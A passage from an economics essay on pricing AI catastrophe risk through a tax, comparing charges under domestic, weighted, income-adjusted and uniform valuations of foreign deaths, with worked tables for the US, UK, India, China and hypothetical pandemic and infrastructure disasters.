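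*Climate change and the re-evaluation of cost-benefit analysis* finds that much of the recent climate research favors equity weights. Anthoff and Tol report that Britain and the European Commission used them for carbon in the early 2000s but avoided them in other policies. They consider this indefensible, because a government that believes a dollar matters more to the poor has to apply that belief to all its decisions. Germany's environment agency also recommends equity-weighted carbon values. Its 2020 guidance gave €195 a ton with future wellbeing discounted at 1 percent a year and €680 without discounting, and the agency has since raised both figures.

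In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4, since rescinded, let agencies weight benefits and costs by income and suggested an exponent of 1.4. Agencies never applied these weights to an AI tax, but the equivalence implies that with a VSL elasticity of 1, an Indian death would count about 2.5 times as much as an American one, and a Malawian death almost five times as much. If the elasticity were 1.5, both would count somewhat less than an American death.

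In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), an economist at George Washington University, reviewed the draft of that circular for the government and opposed its weights. He argues that a weighted total mixes two questions, whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs and whether it distributes them well. He also doubts the evidence behind the weights. He says it may be reasonable to assume that a dollar matters less to a person as she grows richer, but this does not show how much a dollar matters to her compared with somebody else.

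That doubt is strongest for modest differences in income, such as those between neighboring American states. It is much harder to maintain that a dollar matters equally to an average American and to a Malawian with one-fiftieth of the income. The doubt is still a reason to distrust precise weights, since raising the exponent from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the value of a Malawian life by seven. Cordes recommends that agencies publish unweighted results first and show separately who gains and who loses. A tax authority could publish its estimates this way, but the tax needs a single rate. Congress could set one without choosing an exponent by valuing every life at the American level.

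## One AI risk priced under each rule

The training run in the opening example adds a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The World Bank's *Population, Total for World* counts 8,215 million people in 2025, and its *Population, Total for United States* counts 342 million. The run therefore adds 8,215 expected deaths, 342 of them American.

Income-adjusted values also require each country's share of world output. US output in 2025 was $30.8 trillion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product*. That is 26.0 percent of the $118.4 trillion world total in the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. At purchasing power parity, the US share is 14.6 percent, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

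The charges below use a US VSL of $10 million and an income elasticity of 1.

| Rule | Average value of a foreign death | Charge | Multiple of the domestic charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths only | $0 | $3.4 billion | 1 |
| Foreign deaths at one-tenth of the US value | $1 million | $11.3 billion | 3.3 |
| Global, income-adjusted, market exchange rates | $1.2 million | $13.1 billion | 3.8 |
| Global, uniform at the world average, market exchange rates | $1.6 million | $13.1 billion | 3.8 |
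| Global, income-adjusted, purchasing power parity | $2.5 million | $23.4 billion | 6.8 |
| Global, uniform at the world average, purchasing power parity | $2.85 million | $23.4 billion | 6.8 |
| Global, uniform at the US value | $10 million | $82.2 billion | 24 |

At the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, the charge would be $4.9 billion for American deaths alone and $117 billion for all deaths worldwide valued at the US rate. With the OECD's recommended US value of $8.5 million, every charge would be 15 percent lower. Neither value changes the multiples.

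The world-average rows have the same totals as the income-adjusted rows, but American deaths make up a smaller share of them. At market exchange rates, the 342 American deaths account for $3.4 billion of the $13.1 billion total with income-adjusted values and $550 million with the world average.

The figures at purchasing power parity can be checked against the world average that Pega and colleagues calculated for 2024, which is 3.76 million international dollars, based on a US value of $13.4 million. Scaled to a US value of $10 million, their average is $2.8 million, which gives a global charge of $23.1 billion. That is within 2 percent of the $23.4 billion in the table, although they calculated their average country by country from national income rather than from shares of world output.

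The income elasticity matters less for the poorest countries than the argument over it might suggest. The IMF's low-income group has 20 percent of the world's people but 4.5 percent of its output, so those countries contribute only about $1 billion to the $23.4 billion charge. Raising their elasticity from 1 to 1.5 lowers the charge by about 3 percent. Raising it to 1.5 for every country lowers the charge to roughly $15 billion, mostly because of middle-income countries such as China and India. (Both estimates treat everyone in an income group as having the group's average income, with the US counted separately.)

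### Why two shares are enough

When everyone faces the same added risk, the multiples depend on very little. Let *q* be the added probability of extinction and *V* the home country's VSL. The domestic charge is *q* × *V* × home population. With a uniform home value, the global charge is *q* × *V* × world population. Dividing one by the other cancels *q* and *V*:

**global charge ÷ domestic charge = 1 ÷ the country's share of world population**

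With income-adjusted values and an elasticity of 1, a life in every country is worth the same number of years of local output per person, here about 111 ($10 million divided by US output per person of about $90,000). Multiplying by population turns output per person into total output, so all American lives together are worth 111 years of US output and all lives everywhere are worth 111 years of world output. The added probability and the 111 years cancel, which leaves:

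**global charge ÷ domestic charge = 1 ÷ the country's share of world income**

The domestic charge in the example is about 0.011 percent of a year's US output, and the income-adjusted global charge is the same percentage of a year's world output. The income rule fails with any other elasticity, because the total then depends on both the home country's share and how income is spread across countries.

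Once a government decides to count foreign deaths, the charge also depends on how it values each foreign life. The uniform charge divided by the income-adjusted charge equals the home country's average income divided by the world's. For the US, the uniform charge of $82.2 billion is 6.2 times the income-adjusted charge of $13.1 billion, because US output per person is 6.2 times the world average of $14,406 reported by the World Bank.

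The same arithmetic applies to groups of countries. The G7 countries have 9.8 percent of the world's people and 28.3 percent of its output at purchasing power parity. If they taxed AI together and counted only their own deaths, their charge would be 28 percent of the income-adjusted global charge, about twice what the US would levy for its own deaths. If all 43 countries and territories that the IMF classes as advanced did the same, their charge would be 39 percent of that global charge and would leave out 86 percent of the people at risk.

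### The United Kingdom and India

The economies of the United Kingdom and India are almost the same size at market exchange rates. Upstox (2026) reports IMF estimates of $4.26 trillion for the UK and $4.15 trillion for India this year. But India has about 1.48 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, according to JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), while the UK has less than 1% of the world's population.

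The table below scales the American VSL of $10 million to each country's income at market exchange rates, which gives about $6.3 million for a British life and $300,000 for an Indian one. The UK's share of output at market rates comes from the IMF figures in *List of countries by GDP (nominal)*, and India's comes from the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for India*.

| | United States | United Kingdom | India |
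|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 4.2% | 0.86% | 17.8% |
| Share of world output, market exchange rates | 26.0% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Share of world output, purchasing power parity | 14.6% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Domestic charge | $3.4 billion | $450 million | $440 million |
| Global charge, uniform at the home value | $82 billion | $52 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Multiple, uniform home value | 24 | 116 | 5.6 |
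| Multiple, income-adjusted, market exchange rates | 3.8 | 29 | 30 |
| Multiple, income-adjusted, purchasing power parity | 6.8 | 45 | 12 |

A British government that counted only British deaths would ignore more than 99 percent of the people at risk. Britain's global charge is at least 29 times its domestic charge, a higher multiple than any of the American ones. The decision to count foreign deaths therefore affects the British charge far more than the value placed on each one does.

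In India, income adjustment has the opposite effect and raises the global charge. Output per person is about $2,700 there at market rates, compared with an average of about $17,000 for everyone outside India. An Indian tax authority that adjusted for income would value the average foreign life at more than six times an Indian one, so its global charge would be 30 times its domestic charge. If it used the Indian value for everyone, the multiple would be only 5.6. Measuring output at purchasing power parity reduces the income-adjusted multiple to 12, which is still above 5.6.

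The income-adjusted global charge at market rates is $13.1 billion whichever country imposes it, because the same formula sets the value of a death in every country. If India imposed the tax, $3.4 billion of that would be for 342 American deaths and $440 million for nearly 1,500 Indian deaths. India's parliament seems unlikely to pass such a law. In 1995, India's environment minister objected to a report that ranked lives this way, and under this tax the Indian government would be ranking them itself.

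The Indian figures are also the least certain, because they depend heavily on exchange rates. The OECD puts the mean VSL in low- and middle-income countries at about $1 million, more than three times the $300,000 used here. Scaling the American value at purchasing power parity gives India about $1.3 million, which is much closer to the OECD mean. At that value, India's domestic charge would be $1.9 billion instead of $440 million.

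Income adjustment lowers the global multiple for a country richer than the world average and raises it for a poorer one. China, the other main home of frontier AI, is close to the average. It has 17.5 percent of the world's people and 19.6 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, so its multiple is 5.7 with a uniform Chinese value and 5.1 with income-adjusted values. At market rates the income-adjusted multiple is about 6. A Chinese tax authority would need to decide whether to count foreign deaths, but the choice between uniform and income-adjusted values would matter much less.

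### A weight of one-tenth

Valuing each foreign death at one-tenth of the American VSL raises the US charge from $3.4 billion to $11.3 billion, because foreigners outnumber Americans 23 to 1.

For any weight *w* and population share *p*, the multiple is:

**1 + *w* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p***

Every hundredth added to the weight raises the US charge by about $790 million. The proportional increase is largest near zero. Moving from 0 to 0.1 more than triples the charge, whereas moving from 0.5 to 1 less than doubles it, from $43 billion to $82 billion. Someone who wants a charge close to the domestic one therefore has to defend a weight very near zero. Even a weight of 0.1 moves the charge about four-fifths of the way from the domestic charge to the income-adjusted charge at market rates.

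Counting foreign deaths at one-tenth would multiply the UK's domestic charge by 12.5 and India's by less than 1.5. A treaty that required every member to use this weight would therefore raise the UK's charge proportionally much more than India's.

A law would have to say which value the weight applies to. If Congress wrote only "one-tenth" as a compromise, an agency might apply it to income-adjusted values instead of the American VSL. The charge would then be $4.4 billion at market rates or $5.4 billion at purchasing power parity, less than half of $11.3 billion.

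### Catastrophes that kill unequally

Extinction is the easiest case because everyone dies in every country. A smaller AI catastrophe would probably kill a larger share of some populations than of others, so the multiples could be much higher or lower.

Two hypothetical runs each add a one-in-a-million chance of a different disaster. In the first, someone uses the AI to create a pandemic that is deadliest where hospitals are scarce. In the second, someone uses it to bring down power grids and other automated systems, which rich countries depend on most. The death rates are invented for illustration. Both disasters kill 1 percent of Americans, so any difference between the charges comes from deaths elsewhere. The country groups and their shares of population and output come from the IMF, and incomes are measured at purchasing power parity.

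| | Pandemic | Infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in advanced economies | 1% | 1% |
| Death rate in middle-income countries | 3% | 0.1% |
| Death rate in low-income countries | 5% | 0 |
| Expected deaths in the United States | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Expected deaths worldwide | 257 | 17 |
| Charge for US deaths only | $34 million | $34 million |
| Global charge, uniform at the world average | $730 million (21 times) | $48 million (1.4 times) |
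| Global charge, income-adjusted | $540 million (16 times) | $105 million (3.1 times) |
| Global charge, uniform at the US value | $2.6 billion (75 times) | $170 million (4.9 times) |

The domestic charge is the same for both runs, although the pandemic would kill about 15 times as many people. Under that rule, a developer that could afford to prevent only one of the two disasters would have no tax reason to guard against the pandemic instead of the other. Every global rule would give it a reason to do so, and the uniform US value would give it the strongest.

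Adapting the population-share rule means multiplying it by the world's average death rate and dividing by the home country's. The world average is 3.1 percent for the pandemic, so the uniform multiple is 24 × 3.1, or 75. For the attack, the average is about 0.2 percent, which gives a multiple of 4.9. The income-share rule works the same way, except that the average weights each country's death rate by its income. The weighted average is 2.3 percent for the pandemic and 0.45 percent for the attack.

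Compared with income-adjusted values, a world-average value raises the charge for the pandemic by about a third and cuts the charge for the attack by more than half. In the extreme case where the attack killed only Americans, the domestic charge would still be $34 million, but a global charge at the world-average value would be less than $10 million. This looks perverse, because the US government would charge less under the global rule even though all the dead were American.

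Nearly a third of the pandemic's victims live in low-income countries, but their deaths account for only a tenth of the income-adjusted charge. The pandemic charge is therefore more sensitive than the extinction charge to the elasticity used for these countries. Raising that elasticity from 1 to 1.5 lowers the pandemic charge by 7 percent, about twice the effect on the extinction charge.

Real disasters may not follow these patterns. Jones cites 1.3 million Covid-19 deaths in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide, so Americans were almost a fifth of the dead. Applying the US value to every death worldwide would multiply the domestic charge by only about 5.4, not 75. The true multiple was higher because poor countries failed to record many Covid deaths. These countries also have younger populations, which Covid tended to spare but an engineered disease might not. Harm from the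 attack could also spread further than the table assumes, since a long blackout in rich countries would interrupt shipments of medicine, fuel and fertilizer to poor ones.

A tax authority would therefore have to forecast where people would die as well as how many. If it could not, it could reasonably start by assuming equal death rates, but it would then probably overcharge for the infrastructure attack and undercharge for the pandemic.

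### When the probability matters more

All these charges treat the added probability as known, but it is the least certain number in the formula. Jones uses a range of 0 to 2 percent for the total extinction risk. The middle nine-tenths of that range runs from 0.1 to 1.9 percent, a factor of 19. That is slightly less than the factor of 24 between the US domestic charge and the global charge at the US value, but well above the factors of 3.8 and 6.8 for income-adjusted values.

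The AI researchers' survey medians of 5 or 10 percent would widen the range, though they cover more than extinction. An estimate of 10 percent is 100 times an estimate of 0.1 percent, a larger difference than any choice of rule can produce for the United States. All these figures describe the total risk over many years, and the risk added by one run is even harder to estimate.

The comparison is different for other countries. For the United Kingdom, switching from a domestic to a uniform charge has a larger effect than a hundredfold change in the probability. For China, a sixfold change in the probability has as large an effect as switching to any of the global rules.

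Whether either number matters in practice depends on the decision the tax is supposed to influence. Suppose extra testing would cost a US developer $5 billion and halve a run's added risk. Testing saves the developer money once the added risk exceeds these levels:

| Rule | Added risk at which testing pays |
|---|---|
| US deaths only | 2.9 in a million |
| Foreign deaths at one-tenth of the US value | 0.89 in a million |
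| Global, income-adjusted, market exchange rates | 0.76 in a million |
| Global, income-adjusted, purchasing power parity | 0.43 in a million |
| Global, uniform at the US value | 0.12 in a million |

The developer tests under every rule if all credible estimates of the risk are above 2.9 in a million, and under none if they are all below 0.12 in a million. Between those levels, whether it tests depends on the rule. At one in a million, it tests under every rule that gives foreign deaths at least a tenth of the value of American deaths, but not under the domestic rule.

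An authority can also turn a range of probabilities into a single rate by using their average, because the charge rises in proportion to the probability. If officials think the added risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 in a million, the average is 3.7 in a million and the domestic charge is $12.6 billion. Using the middle estimate would give $3.4 billion. Most of the increase comes from the highest estimate, so officials would spend much of their time arguing about how much weight to give it.

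Better evaluations could eventually narrow that argument by showing whether a model can help someone build a pathogen, and the authority would revise the probability accordingly. But evaluating a model can't determine how much a death in Lagos should count in a US tax.

The rule also matters more when the authority compares one danger with another. If it overestimates the probabilities of both the pandemic and the infrastructure attack tenfold, both charges are ten times too high, but their ratio is unchanged. The developer still pays 15 times as much for the pandemic risk as for the attack risk under a uniform US value, while under a domestic charge it pays the same for both, as it would even if the probabilities were accurate.
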